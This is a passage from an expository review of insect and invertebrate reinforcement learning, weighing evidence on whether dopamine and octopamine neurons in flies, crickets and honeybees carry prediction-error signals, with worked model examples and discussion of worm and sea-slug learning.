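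In general, the ceiling equals the constant strengthening minus the Kenyon cells' direct drive to the dopamine neurons. If that drive were 1 in the example, the ceiling would fall to 2. Blocking that connection should therefore let flies learn more, but when experimenters blocked it, learning fell by about 25%. Bennett and colleagues point out that the block may also have affected other inputs to the dopamine neurons.

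If error theories are right, a shock beyond the ceiling would remain unpleasant however well the fly predicted it, because the error no longer disappears with experience. That would help these theories with the case of the fully expected painful injection, but only for punishments too strong for the brain to predict in full.

Bennett and colleagues also built a version without the ceiling, in which rewards and punishments have opposite effects on each dopamine neuron, one exciting it and the other inhibiting it. Output neurons also inhibit the dopamine neurons of their own sign through intermediate cells. Each dopamine neuron then carries the full error. This version requires synapses onto one type of output neuron to respond to both types of dopamine neuron, whereas most experiments find that a compartment's dopamine neurons all have the same sign.

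Bennett and colleagues compared both versions with 439 behavioural experiments from 14 earlier studies. Of these, 235 were controls, and in the others experimenters had silenced or activated particular neurons during training or testing. The predicted effects of these interventions on the flies' choices correlated with the measured effects at 0.68 for the version with the ceiling and 0.65 for the version without it. This is a reasonable fit for such simple models, but they did not run a raw-signal model on the same data, so the correlations don't show that the fly needs an error signal.

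### Why learning about one odour cannot settle the question

A raw signal can produce the same learning curve as a prediction error if synapses also recover. Take the rule from the example and replace d with r + m−, the firing of the reward dopamine neuron:

change in m− = 0.5(3 − r − m−) = −0.5r + 0.5(3 − m−)

A raw reward signal produces the first part of the result. The second part is a recovery that restores half of the strength the synapses have lost. If this recovery happened inside the synapses, the avoidance output would take the same values, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25, without any feedback to the dopamine neurons. It would also rise again in the same way when the reward stopped.

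Bennett and colleagues mention forgetting of this kind as an alternative to their model, along with dopamine neurons that respond less to repeated stimulation. So neither a levelling learning curve nor an unrewarded odour's loss of attraction can show that flies use prediction errors. The activity of the dopamine neurons can distinguish these explanations, because it should fall from 5 to 3.25 over four trials if feedback is at work and stay at 5 if the synapses recover by themselves. What an animal learns when two cues arrive together can also distinguish them.

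### Blocking

Suppose cue X already predicts a reward of 2, and the animal now gets X with a new cue, Y, and the same reward. A learner that uses prediction errors subtracts the two cues' combined prediction from the reward. The error is 2 − (2 + 0) = 0, so it learns nothing about Y. Psychologists call weak learning about the added cue blocking, and they first described it in rats. With a raw reward signal and synapses that recover independently, Y gains 0.5 × 2 = 1 on the first trial, just as it would without X.

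The clearest demonstration in an insect comes from crickets. Terao, Matsumoto and Mizunami (2015), in *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning*, kept adult males without water for four days and then used drops of water as the reward. One group had four trials pairing a visual pattern with water, then four pairing the pattern and a peppermint odour together with water. A control group had the pattern and the water separately, four times each, before the same combined training. The researchers measured how long each cricket explored each of two odours, peppermint and vanilla, before training and half an hour afterwards.

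The control crickets came to prefer peppermint (p = 0.00018), but the crickets that already knew the pattern did not reliably do so (p = 0.077). The second group may still have learned something, so the direct comparison between the groups is more informative, and it shows a clear difference (p = 0.0011). Blocking also occurred when crickets learned the odour first and the pattern was the new cue.

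Blocking might also happen because an animal stops paying attention to a cue that adds no information. In the best-known version of that idea, attention drops only after one trial with both cues, so a single such trial should produce normal learning about the new cue. But Terao and colleagues found blocking in crickets after one trial with both cues. The crickets also extended their mouthparts towards the odour about as often whether or not they had learned about the pattern, so they were probably still noticing the odour.

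Their most unusual experiment used only one cue. They injected crickets with epinastine, a drug that blocks octopamine receptors, and gave them four pairings of peppermint with water. The next day, without a new dose, they gave one more pairing. On their model, the drug prevents the crickets from learning to approach the odour but not from learning that it predicts water. The water should then no longer surprise them, so the extra pairing should not teach them to approach the odour. The crickets showed no significant learning from the extra pairing (p = 0.27), while crickets that had received the odour and the water separately under the drug learned well (p = 0.00061).

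Theories based on competition between cues can't explain that result, since there was no second cue. But nobody measured the hidden prediction. It was inferred from the missing learning, and the result would look the same if pairing the odour with water under the drug made the odour harder to learn about for some other reason. Terao and colleagues' own model is also only partly an error model, because a prediction error governs the synapses that produce the learned response, but the full-strength water signal governs those that store the prediction.

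The cricket experiments show that an insect brain can learn as though it computes errors. They provide little evidence about dopamine in flies, because they used rewards, and earlier drug experiments by the same group suggest that crickets signal reward with octopamine and punishment with dopamine.

Terao and colleagues cite two failed attempts to find blocking in fruit flies. Webb's (2024) survey of 25 years of mushroom body models, *Beyond prediction error*, describes a mixed record in honeybees, where an early report of blocking between odours did not hold up under careful controls. In locusts, however, experimenters found strong blocking with cues from different senses.

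Bennett and colleagues give a reason why a fly that uses prediction errors might still fail to show blocking. The delta rule assumes that the brain's response to X and Y together is the sum of its responses to each. Kenyon cell responses don't add in this way, because inhibition changes which cells fire when two odours mix. Suppose X activates ten Kenyon cells, each contributing 0.2 to a prediction of 2. If only two of them fire when X comes with Y, the prediction drops to 0.4, leaving an error of 1.6. The fly then learns almost as much about Y as if it had never met X.

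In their simulations, the amount of blocking depended on how much the mixture changed the responses to X. If the mixture changed the responses to Y instead, something that looked like blocking appeared because the simulated fly learned about the altered responses, and this learning did not carry over when Y came alone. In Terao and colleagues' control for this problem, crickets trained on the odour and pattern together preferred the odour as much as crickets trained on the odour alone.

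So the failures to find blocking in flies don't count strongly against prediction errors. But if Kenyon cells can always be used to explain missing blocking, blocking experiments cannot refute the prediction-error hypothesis. To avoid this, researchers could measure the overlap between the Kenyon cells' responses to X alone and to the mixture, and use it to predict how much blocking a fly should show. Cues from different senses would also be a fairer test. Lazar and Zhou (2026), in *The Connectome and the Quest for the Functional Logic*, note that some types of Kenyon cell receive only visual input, so a colour and an odour should interfere with each other less than two odours do.

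In a related test on fly larvae, the training dish acts as a second cue. Larvae that get sugar and an odour at separate times later tend to avoid the odour, even though it was never paired with anything bad. A prediction error explains this if the larvae learn to expect sugar in the dish. When the odour arrives without sugar, the error is negative, and the odour's learned value falls below zero. *Cognitive limits of larval Drosophila* reports that the avoidance does not appear when the larvae have no chance to connect the dish with sugar, as this explanation predicts. The paper also cites a mushroom body model that produces such avoidance without prediction errors, so the result supports an error signal but does not require one.

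### When the expected outcome does not come

Extinction, the loss of a learned response when the outcome stops coming, can separate the accounts if we look at which neurons the fly uses for it. Bennett and colleagues cite two studies by Felsenberg and colleagues, *Re-evaluation of learned information in Drosophila* (2017) and *Integration of parallel opposing memories underlies memory extinction* (2018). The experimenters trained flies with an odour and a reward or punishment, then exposed them to the odour alone. When they blocked transmission from punishment dopamine neurons during this second exposure, flies trained with reward kept their learned approach. When they blocked reward dopamine neurons, flies trained with punishment kept their learned avoidance.

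Extinction needs dopamine neurons of the opposite sign, so the synapses do not just recover on their own. The results fit a circuit in which a missing reward acts somewhat like a punishment and a missing punishment acts somewhat like a reward.

However, blocking a neuron shows that the fly needs its output, not that the neuron fires more when the shock is missing. In the worked example, three trials with a shock of 2 lower the approach output to 1.25 and the prediction to −1.75. On a trial without the shock, the approach output recovers to 2.125 and the prediction rises to −0.875, while the reward dopamine neuron stays at its baseline of 3. Blocking that neuron removes the dopamine that normally keeps the avoidance output steady, so the avoidance output rises to 4.5 and the prediction falls to −2.375. Extinction then appears to fail, even though the neuron's firing did not change when the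 shock was missing.

Felsenberg and colleagues found stronger evidence in M6, an output neuron that promotes avoidance. M6 responded less to the odour after the expected punishment failed to come. In the simple model the avoidance output would not change at this point, so the weakening suggests that reward dopamine neurons do become more active when a punishment is missing. It also suggests that extinction adds a new memory of the opposite sign instead of erasing the old one, as the title of the 2018 study indicates. The delta rule stores only one number for each cue, so it cannot represent two opposing memories.

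### Learning from a predictor, and choosing between rewards

In second-order conditioning, an experimenter pairs one odour with sugar and later pairs a second odour with the first, without sugar. The delta rule predicts no attraction to the second odour, because the second stage has no reinforcement. Flies do learn this attraction, and Bennett and colleagues point out that the temporal-difference error explains it. If the first odour has a predicted value of 2 and the discount γ is 0.9, the error when the first odour follows the second is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, so the fly learns that the second odour is good.

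The subtraction does not change the result of this calculation, because the second odour initially predicts nothing. A dopamine neuron that fired to any odour the fly had learned to like would produce the same learning. Second-order conditioning therefore shows that learned predictions can act as reinforcement, which a signal of raw reward alone could not achieve, but it does not show that dopamine neurons subtract those predictions from the reward.

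A fly's choices between rewards can show whether it keeps graded predictions. *Learning a reward distribution with reward prediction errors* (Bennett and Nowotny, 2019) describes matching in flies, whose relative preferences for foods follow the foods' relative nutritional and energetic values. If a raw reward signal drove the synapses for every rewarded odour to zero, a well-trained fly would be indifferent between a good food and a better one. Predictions could settle at different values if dopamine signalled prediction errors, but also if it carried a raw reward signal and the synapses recovered.

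Matching also depends on how the fly turns predictions into choices. The model of Bennett and colleagues uses a softmax rule, which makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between predictions. For example, the rule can be tuned so that a fly choosing between foods with values 1 and 2 picks the better one two thirds of the time. If both values double, strict matching still gives two thirds because their ratio is the same, but the softmax rule gives 80% because their difference has doubled. A fly could therefore have accurate predictions without matching its choices to them, so matching data can't test the learning rule separately from the choice rule.

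### Recordings from dopamine neurons

A direct test is to record a dopamine neuron while the fly learns. According to Bennett and colleagues, Dylla and colleagues did this while repeatedly pairing an odour with a reinforcer, and the dopamine responses declined, as a prediction error signal should. But they declined about as much when the odour and the reinforcer came 90 seconds apart, so Dylla and colleagues concluded that the decline had nothing to do with association and that the neurons did not signal prediction errors. Bennett and colleagues consider the evidence too weak to decide either way, partly because a 90-second gap might not completely remove the association.

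Dylla and colleagues also found that dopamine neurons responded more strongly to the odour after training. Bennett and colleagues' models predict a weaker response, but a temporal-difference error could produce a stronger one, as in the monkeys whose dopamine neurons came to respond to the cue.

Huang, Luo and colleagues (2024) made the largest set of recordings, in *Dopamine-mediated interactions between short- and long-term memory dynamics*. They used voltage imaging, which shows individual spikes as well as drops in firing that older calcium methods tend to miss. In more than 500 flies, they recorded five types of PPL1 dopamine neuron, the group that responds to shock, and six types of output neuron.

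Shocks raised the firing of three of the five types of dopamine neuron, and sugar lowered the firing of four. Huang and colleagues also measured how strongly flies on a small trackball turned towards or away from five odours. In four of the five types, the response to an odour followed its innate attractiveness. Attractive odours tended to lower the firing, and repulsive ones tended to raise it. These neurons therefore signal more than shock, and their firing can rise or fall from baseline, as an error signal must.

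Huang and colleagues then combined an odour with shocks while recording from the dopamine neuron that supplies the α3 compartment. They tested 16 flies with an attractive odour and 16 with a repulsive one. The response to the odour and shocks together was indistinguishable from the sum of the responses to each alone. An attractive odour therefore reduced the response to the shocks, and a repulsive odour increased it.

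A prediction error would subtract the predicted punishment from the actual one. If a repulsive odour counts as a predicted punishment of 1 and the shock has strength 2, the delta rule gives an error of 1 in the direction of punishment. The temporal-difference rule without discounting gives 1 when the odour arrives and 1 when the shock comes, for a total of 2. Adding the odour and shock responses would give 3, and the recordings fit addition. A defender of prediction errors can say that an innate dislike is not a prediction in the relevant sense, and that these flies had not learned to expect the shock from the odour. But Huang and colleagues describe innate valences as predictions that may promote survival, and on that description the neuron adds the prediction to the outcome.

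Training also changed the neurons in the direction that would amplify learning. Before training, the attractive odour lowered the α3 dopamine neuron's firing. After six rounds in which a 30-second odour came with shocks, the odour raised the neuron's firing, but an hour later it lowered it again. Huang and colleagues traced the change to the γ1pedc output neuron, which inhibits the α3 dopamine neuron. Learning weakens the odour's drive to γ1pedc, which then inhibits the α3 dopamine neuron less. The α3 dopamine neuron therefore responds more to the odour and helps to form a longer-lasting memory.

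The γ1pedc output neuron attracts flies when active, so in Bennett and colleagues' model it should excite punishment dopamine neurons. Learning about a punishment would then reduce the next punishment signal. If γ1pedc inhibits those neurons instead, the punishment signal grows stronger as the fly learns. The flies' behaviour supports inhibition. When Huang and colleagues used light to keep γ1pedc active during the odour, memory three hours later was worse than in control flies that got the same light, with 12 flies in each group. Without the light, both kinds of fly remembered normally.

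At least in α3, the feedback seems to control whether the memory of a repeated punishment is stored long-term. Other compartments may still compute errors, but the α3 result shows that feedback from output neurons to dopamine neurons is not by itself evidence of a prediction error. This matters because such feedback is very common. In the larva, according to Webb's account of the wiring data, direct and indirect feedback from output neurons can supply more than half of a dopamine neuron's input.

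Research on single neurons has since shown more specialization. *Four individually identified paired dopamine neurons signal taste punishment in larval Drosophila* (2025) reports that four dopamine neurons on each side of the larva's brain each encode a different aspect of punishment, with one especially important for salt. Activating either of two of them could replace the punishment in training. These findings don't settle whether the neurons signal a prediction error, because a neuron that responds to salt could signal either the full punishment or the difference between the punishment and what the larva expected.

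### Many signals in one population

If different dopamine neurons carry different signals, the prediction error might exist only in the combined activity of the whole group. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021), in *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, explored this with a simulated mushroom body of 200 Kenyon cells, 20 output neurons, 20 dopamine neurons and 60 feedback neurons. As a stand-in for evolution and development, they first adjusted the connections among the output, dopamine and feedback neurons until the network could learn new associations well, without deciding in advance what the dopamine neurons should signal. They then fixed those connections and let the network learn new odours only through the fly's plasticity rule, which depends on the order of odour and dopamine.

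The trained networks could learn simple associations even without feedback among these neurons. Only those with the feedback also managed extinction and second-order conditioning, which both require the network to use one learned association to change or create another.

By Webb's description, some individual dopamine neurons in these networks signalled the reward or punishment itself, some signalled what a trained odour predicted, and some changed their firing when an expected outcome did not come. A suitably weighted combination of activity across the population rose and fell as the prediction error would.

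This may be the best way to reconcile the mixed recordings with the behavioural evidence for errors, but it is less helpful to a theory that identifies valence with the error. With 20 neurons that respond to many things, an observer can find weighted combinations that track many quantities besides the prediction error. If no cell computes a combination, there is no obvious reason to think it is what the fly feels, if it feels anything. Each synapse still responds only to the dopamine in its own compartment. The dopamine neurons' main patterns of activity in Jiang and Litwin-Kumar's networks also changed with the task, for instance when the researchers trained them to detect novelty.

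Dopamine neurons also affect behaviour directly, in ways that don't match the learning they produce. Lozada-Perdomo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons*, activated the whole population of reward dopamine neurons. The flies showed immediate aversion in tests of feeding, movement and place preference, but they were later attracted to a cue that had been paired with the activation. The researchers think both effects probably involve the same output neurons. Dopamine neurons can activate these output neurons directly, which would cause the immediate aversion, while the dopamine weakens the cue's synapses onto them, which would make the cue attractive later.

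Activating every reward neuron together is artificial, and sugar might not have this effect. But the experiment shows that a dopamine signal can act as a reward in learning while causing avoidance at the time. Anyone defending an error theory would have to accept that these flies were experiencing something pleasant while they moved away from it, or explain why this activity does not count as a positive error. *Individual dopaminergic neurons induce unique, yet overlapping combinations of behavioural modulations* (Toshima, Behrad and colleagues, 2026) reports that even single dopamine neurons differ in their effects on learning about safety, memory retrieval and movement.

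### Do the models agree?

Webb doubts that the mushroom body's main function is to reduce prediction error, partly because models built from its known connections can learn without doing so. She describes a circuit of six dopamine neurons and six output neurons, assembled from experiments on small groups of cells, in which no output neuron directly reduces the signal that trains it. In this circuit, positive feedback keeps memories stable and moves them between compartments. Webb also warns that relying on an established theory can distort what researchers see in the mushroom body.

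Webb also describes a way for flies to learn from errors without any error in the dopamine. In this proposal, dopamine sets a target for the output neuron, and the synapses change until the output reaches the target. The subtraction happens in the output neuron. If feedback instead reduces the dopamine, as in Bennett and colleagues' circuit, dopamine release should fall during learning, and silencing the output neuron should increase learning. If dopamine sets a target, its release should rise, and silencing the output neuron should impair learning. Webb reports that the existing evidence from flies is contradictory and that both mechanisms may operate. For a theory of valence, this means that recordings from dopamine neurons alone could miss the error even if the fly computes one.

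In August 2026, Lazar and Zhou also concluded that modellers have not agreed on what triggers synaptic changes in the mushroom body. They relied on Webb's survey, so their conclusion isn't independent evidence for her view. They added that most models leave out APL and DPM, two giant neurons that connect with cells throughout the mushroom body. They also noted that recent experiments suggest DPM is central to setting the time window in which an odour and dopamine can become linked. A model without DPM can still match the flies' choices, as Bennett and colleagues' model does, but it would have to assume the timing that a temporal-difference error needs.

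## Octopamine and the honeybee neuron that stands in for sugar

In flies, many dopamine neurons carry reward and punishment signals, so it is hard to establish what any one of them contributes. In the honeybee, activating a single neuron can replace sugar water as the reward during learning. The neuron releases octopamine, a chemical relative of dopamine, and an influential computer model from the 1990s treated the neuron as a source of prediction errors.

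### One cell in place of a reward

A hungry bee sticks out its proboscis, the tube it drinks through, when sugar water touches its antennae. If an odour comes just before the sugar, the bee soon extends its proboscis to the odour alone, sometimes after a single pairing. The lecture slides *Predictive Hebbian Learning* (Touretzky, 2019) describe the usual method. The experimenter waxes the bee's back to a metal table, blows the odour over the bee and touches sugar water to its antenna and proboscis. Because the bee stays still, the experimenter can keep a fine electrode inside one of its neurons throughout.

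Hammer (1993), in *An Identified Neuron Mediates the Unconditioned Stimulus in Associative Olfactory Learning*, used this method to find a neuron called VUMmx1. It collects taste signals in the lower part of the brain and sends branches on both sides to the antennal lobes, where odour signals first arrive; the calyces of the mushroom bodies, where the Kenyon cells receive their input; and the lateral horns. Sugar makes VUMmx1 fire a long burst of spikes that continues after the sugar has gone.

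In the main experiment, the bee smelled an odour, but instead of giving it sugar, Hammer passed current through the electrode to make VUMmx1 fire. He then presented the odour alone and recorded the electrical activity of M17, a muscle that moves the proboscis. The odour produced a stronger response than before.

The current might simply have made the bees more excitable, so Hammer gave some bees the current before the odour instead of after it. These bees got the same odour and stimulation, but their response to the odour grew less. Hammer made the same comparison with real sugar.

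The response after stimulation was weaker than after sugar, and Touretzky notes that other neurons may therefore carry part of the reward signal. One candidate is a sister cell with almost the same branches. The experiment shows that firing in VUMmx1 is enough to replace sugar in this kind of training. Showing that bees need VUMmx1 would require silencing it and finding that they no longer learned from sugar.

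### Where octopamine has to go

VUMmx1 reaches several places where odour signals also arrive, and stimulating the whole cell can't show which of them matter for learning. In *Multiple Sites of Associative Odor Learning as Revealed by Local Brain Microinjections*, Hammer and Menzel (1998) paired an odour with octopamine injected into one place at a time, again without sugar.

| Injection site | Lasting increase in the response to the odour |
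|---|---|
| Antennal lobe | Yes |
| Calyces of the mushroom body | Yes |
| Lateral protocerebral lobe, the region around the lateral horn | No |

The increases depended on pairing the odour with the injection, so octopamine did not just make bees readier to feed. Bees that got octopamine in the calyces responded more only after the training trials, not during them. Hammer and Menzel concluded that the antennal lobes and calyces are at least partly independent sites of learning and may contribute differently to forming and consolidating a memory.

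Octopamine did not produce learning in the lateral protocerebral lobe, so its arrival where odour and reward signals meet is not always enough for learning. One possible reason is a shortage of receptors. The review *Olfactory coding in honeybees* reports that the lateral horn has fewer octopamine receptors than the antennal lobes and mushroom bodies.

In *Modulation of early olfactory processing by an octopaminergic reinforcement pathway*, Farooqui, Robinson and colleagues tested whether bees need octopamine in the antennal lobe. They blocked an octopamine receptor there with the drug mianserin, or reduced the amount of it with double-stranded RNA that silences its gene. Both treatments impaired learning and recall, but the bees could still tell odours apart. The effect on recall suggests that octopamine does more than signal the reward during training.

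### Learned odours and expected sugar

Once a bee has learned that an odour comes with sugar, the odour alone makes VUMmx1 fire. Monkey dopamine neurons also respond to learned cues, but a neuron can do this without subtracting predictions from rewards. To tell whether VUMmx1 does that subtraction, we need to know how it responds when the expected sugar arrives and when it doesn't.

Suppose a trained bee predicts a reward of 0.8 from an odour, and the sugar that follows is worth 1. If the bee expects no further reward, a temporal-difference error without discounting would be 0.2 when the sugar arrives, whereas a raw reward signal that learned odours can also trigger would be 1.

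| Event | Prediction error | Raw reward signal plus a learned response |
|---|---|---|
| The odour arrives | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The sugar follows | 0.2 | 1 |
| The sugar fails to come | −0.8 | 0 |

Later reviews from Hammer's laboratory in Berlin report that sugar excites VUMmx1 much less after an odour that predicts it than after an odour the bee has learned comes without sugar. This matches the error column's prediction for expected sugar. However, the neuron has just fired in response to the learned odour, so it might respond weakly to anything that came next. Giving a larger drop of sugar solution than usual would help test this, since an error signal should grow when the reward exceeds the prediction.

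A missing reward is a harder test of whether VUMmx1 signals errors in both directions, because a neuron can signal a negative error only by firing below its resting rate, and one that fires slowly at rest has little room to do so. The evidence is stronger that VUMmx1 signals better-than-expected outcomes than that it signals both kinds of error. Hammer claimed only that the neuron's behaviour was compatible with a role in more complex learning, and Touretzky lists blocking and extinction among the things VUMmx1 may or may not explain.

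Drug experiments on crickets also suggest that learned cues activate the octopamine system. *Roles of octopaminergic and dopaminergic neurons in appetitive and aversive memory recall* reports that the octopamine blocker epinastine impaired reward-based second-order conditioning. If octopamine provides the learning signal in the unrewarded second stage, the learned cue must be able to trigger its release.

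### A simulated bee with one teaching neuron

Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Foraging in an Uncertain Environment Using Predictive Hebbian Learning*, proposed a model in which a neuron like VUMmx1 computes the error. They wanted to explain experiments by the ecologist Leslie Real, who let bumblebees forage on artificial flowers. Every blue flower held 2 microlitres of nectar. A third of the yellow flowers held 6 microlitres and the rest were empty, so the two colours held the same amount on average. The bees made 85% of their visits to the blue flowers. When Real swapped the colours, the bees changed their preference within one to three visits.

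The model has one input unit for blue and one for yellow. Each connects to a neuron called P, which plays the part of VUMmx1, through a weight that can change. Another unit responds to nectar and connects to P through a fixed weight. If V is the total input from the colour units and r is the input from nectar, P's output at time t is the temporal-difference error without discounting:

error(t) = r(t) + V(t) − V(t − 1)

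P can compute this if it responds to changes in its colour input but not to constant input, as some cells in the retina do. The bee gets no nectar while it flies between flowers, so the error is just the change in V. If the bee has learned to expect more nectar from blue, turning from a yellow flower to a blue one makes P fire more, which biases the bee towards landing. The same signal therefore steers the bee in flight and changes the weights when the bee lands.

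For their simulations Montague and colleagues simplified this to one update per flower. The weight w for the colour the bee has just visited changes by the delta rule, with a learning rate λ, and a softmax rule then turns the two weights into a choice of the next colour:

probability of yellow = e^(μ × yellow weight) ÷ (e^(μ × yellow weight) + e^(μ × blue weight))

A larger μ makes the bee choose the better colour more consistently. Values of μ from 2.8 to 6.0 gave similar results. The model also assumes that r levels off as the amount of nectar rises, so a flower with three times the nectar is worth less than three times as much to the bee.

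With λ set to 0.9, the simulated bee made 83% of its visits to blue while blue was the constant colour, compared with 85% for the five real bees. After the colours swapped, its visits to blue fell to 20%, compared with 23% for the real bees. The real bees varied more from trial to trial and slightly preferred blue from the start. Real also got his bees to visit both colours equally by raising the average nectar in the variable flowers. The model matched these indifference points better with λ at 0.9 than at 0.1.

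The model bee mostly avoids yellow flowers because finding one empty makes it unlikely to choose yellow on the next visit. Suppose a blue flower is worth 0.5, a full yellow flower 0.9 and an empty one 0, and μ is 5. Both weights start at 0.5. If the bee tries a yellow flower and finds it empty, the yellow weight falls to 0.05, and the chance that it picks yellow next time is about 10%. If it then found a full yellow flower, the weight would rise to about 0.82 and the chance to 83%, but two in three yellow flowers are empty. Over a long run with these values, the bee makes about 88% of its visits to blue flowers.

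Much of this preference for blue comes from the learning rate. If nectar's value were exactly proportional to its volume, say 0.3 for a blue flower and 0.9 for a full yellow one, the model bee would still make about 73% of its visits to blue. After an empty yellow flower, the bee avoids yellow and so misses the full flowers that would raise its estimate. The bee might look risk-averse, although nothing in the model represents risk.

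The fit to the bees' choices is good, but it says little about whether VUMmx1 really computes an error. With λ at 0.9, the rule can also be written as:

w becomes 0.1w + 0.9r

As with the fly's learning curves, a raw reward signal would fit equally well if the synapses also lost strength, in this case nine tenths of it at each visit. Under either explanation, the bee remembers little beyond the last flower it visited of each colour.

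Montague and Dayan, with Sejnowski and a fourth researcher, Person, published a fuller version in 1995 that let the simulated bee fly over a three-dimensional field. As Touretzky sets it out, the model's inputs are changes in how much blue, yellow and neutral colour the bee sees. The weight for neutral is fixed at −0.5, so seeing more of it lowers P's output. At each moment the bee either keeps its heading or turns in a random direction, and it is less likely to turn when the error is high:

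probability of turning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(m × error + b))

The constants m and b set how sharply the bee reacts. The bee needs no map or plan to reach the better flowers, because it keeps going while things look better than a moment ago. Bacteria find food in a similar way, although they don't learn which colours go with food.

The anatomy matches the model less well. VUMmx1 sends branches to the parts of the bee's brain that process odours, whereas the model bee learns about colours. Montague and colleagues suggested that similar neurons might carry the reward signal for visual learning. In their model, learning happens at the synapses onto P. This would explain why a learned odour excites VUMmx1, but the best-studied learning in the fly happens at synapses from Kenyon cells onto output neurons.

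### Octopamine before dopamine

Fly experiments at first seemed to extend the bee findings. In 2003 Schwaerzel and colleagues reported that flies need octopamine to learn that an odour comes with sugar, and dopamine to learn that it comes with a shock. Both memories depended on the same set of about 700 Kenyon cells. The results suggested that insects in general use octopamine for reward and dopamine for punishment.

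The division did not hold in the fly, where Liu and colleagues found in 2012 that the PAM dopamine neurons carry the sugar signal. Earlier experimenters had probably missed them because their genetic method for silencing dopamine neurons reached few cells in that cluster.

In the same year, Burke and colleagues found that activating octopamine neurons in place of sugar gave flies a short-lived memory, but that this depended on dopamine neurons that respond to octopamine. When they activated the dopamine neurons directly, flies learned even if they could not make octopamine. In reward learning, octopamine therefore acts mostly before dopamine. It also seems to signal only part of the reward, mainly the sweetness. Flies could learn from a nourishing sugar without octopamine, but they needed it to learn from a sweet sugar with no food value.

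If bees work the same way, VUMmx1 would supply the reward input to the teaching neurons, whereas P in the model is the teaching neuron itself. Any subtraction of the expected reward could happen before VUMmx1, after it or in both places.

It is unsettled whether bees work this way. *Olfactory coding in honeybees*, published in 2021, still gives VUMmx1 a direct role in reward memory, because it responds to sugar, reaches all the main odour centres and can replace the sugar in training. This evidence does not exclude a dopamine step. According to the review, it is also unclear whether Kenyon cells have octopamine receptors, so octopamine in the calyces may act on other cells first. The evidence for a direct route is better in the antennal lobe, where neurons do have the receptors and Farooqui and colleagues' treatments impaired learning. Researchers settled the order in flies by using genetic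 methods to switch chosen groups of neurons on and off, which is much harder in bees.

### Reinforcement without the taste

Sugar stimulates a hungry bee's taste receptors, makes the bee extend its proboscis, feeds it and causes it to learn about whatever came just before. Hammer's current produced the learning without stimulating the taste receptors or feeding the bee. An odour can therefore gain behavioural valence without the bee tasting anything sweet or becoming less hungry.

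The stimulated bee is an awkward case for a theory that identifies pleasantness with a reinforcement signal. If VUMmx1's firing is the pleasantness, or directly causes it, the bee briefly felt pleasure without tasting anything. A defender can accept this, since people sometimes describe a good mood that isn't about anything in particular. A sceptic can say that the current strengthened the link between an odour and a feeding reflex, and that the bee felt nothing pleasant.

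The experiment showed that VUMmx1 is a sufficient trigger in a bee that already has an odour system, modifiable synapses and a feeding response. Because Hammer stimulated the neuron with the rest of the bee's brain in place, the result does not show that one cell is enough for valence.

Burke and colleagues' results make it harder to say where valence arises. Experimenters can start the same learning at an octopamine neuron or one step later at a dopamine neuron, so a neuron's ability to replace sugar does not show that valence arises in that neuron, if it arises in any one cell. In 1995 a theorist might have pointed to VUMmx1. Now, at least for flies, the theorist would have a reason to point to dopamine neurons, and might have to revise that answer too if biologists find that the synapses can be made to change without them.

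## Learning in worms, sea slugs, jellyfish and animals without a brain

Hammer stimulated VUMmx1 in a bee with a working brain, but other animals learn from good and bad outcomes with far fewer cells, and some still learn after their head is removed or their spinal cord is cut. If learning from reinforcement were enough for felt valence, even the animals with no head or a cut spinal cord would have it.

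### A worm that learns from infection

In hermaphrodites of the roundworm *C. elegans*, the sex that most laboratories study, eight of the 302 neurons release dopamine. These eight sense the texture of the bacteria the worm eats. Sawin, Ranganathan and Horvitz (2000) found in *C. elegans Locomotory Rate Is Modulated by the Environment* that well-fed worms need dopamine to slow down when they crawl onto food. Starved worms slow down more, and the extra slowing depends on serotonin.

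Zhang, Lu and Bargmann (2005), in *Pathogenic bacteria induce aversive olfactory learning in Caenorhabditis elegans*, kept worms for some hours on bacteria that infect them, then let the worms choose between the smells of harmful and harmless bacteria. Untrained worms tended to prefer the harmful kind, and trained worms avoided it. Infection raised serotonin in a pair of sensory neurons called ADF. Mutants that could not make serotonin did not learn, but restoring serotonin production in ADF enabled them to.

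Serotonin can also act as a sign of food. When Nuttley, Atkinson-Leadbeater and van der Kooy (2002) exposed worms to an attractive almond-like odour without food, the worms later approached it less. Food during the exposure prevented this decline, and so did serotonin without food. Dopamine contributes to a similar kind of learning, in which worms come to avoid salt after going hungry in its presence. Voglis and Tavernarakis (2008) found that mutants lacking an ion channel in their dopamine neurons learned this poorly, and that boosting dopamine signalling corrected this deficit.

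The worm has modulatory teaching signals, which also affect how it moves and feeds. These experiments can be explained without a prediction error, because a signal of infection or food that expectation did not reduce would have the same effects. Whether serotonin acts as a positive or negative signal in the worm depends on which cells release it and which receive it, much as dopamine's effect in the fly depends on the compartment.

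### Serotonin and dopamine in a sea slug

The sea slug *Aplysia* pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, the spout through which it expels water. After a shock to the tail, even a light touch produces a strong withdrawal. This increased response after a noxious stimulus is called sensitisation. Rethink Priorities' *Features Relevant to Invertebrate Sentience, Part 3* notes that it also occurs in the single-celled *Spirostomum*. In *Aplysia*, the shock causes neurons to release serotonin onto the siphon's sensory neurons. Serotonin raises cyclic AMP inside them, and they then release more transmitter onto the motor neurons each time they fire. One shock strengthens the reflex for minutes, while several spaced shocks can strengthen it for a day or more.

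A variant of the mechanism behind sensitisation links the shock to a particular cue, which sensitisation itself does not do. In *A Cellular Mechanism of Classical Conditioning in Aplysia* (1983), Hawkins, Abrams and colleagues made some sensory neurons fire just before a tail shock. The connections of these neurons strengthened more than those of neurons that were silent or fired at another time. Firing lets calcium into the cell, and the calcium increases the amount of cyclic AMP the cell makes in response to serotonin. Learning here depends on the same two factors as in the fly's γ1pedc compartment, activity in the input cell and a modulator, but the synapse gets stronger rather than weaker.

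Dopamine is involved in a different kind of learning in *Aplysia*. In *Operant Reward Learning in Aplysia*, Brembs, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2002) implanted electrodes on a nerve that contains dopamine fibres and carries signals about food to the feeding circuit. They stimulated the nerve each time a slug made a biting movement, with no food present. Other slugs got the same stimulation regardless of what they did. After ten minutes of training, the first group bit more often, and still did a day later.

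The training also made B51, a neuron active during biting, easier to excite. The researchers then removed B51, kept it alive in a dish and made it fire with an injected current. A puff of dopamine straight after the firing made the cell easier to excite, as training had, but a later puff did not. The cell had no synapses with other neurons, so this kind of learning can occur through a change in one cell's excitability. The dopamine was a raw signal because the experimenters delivered the same amount every time.

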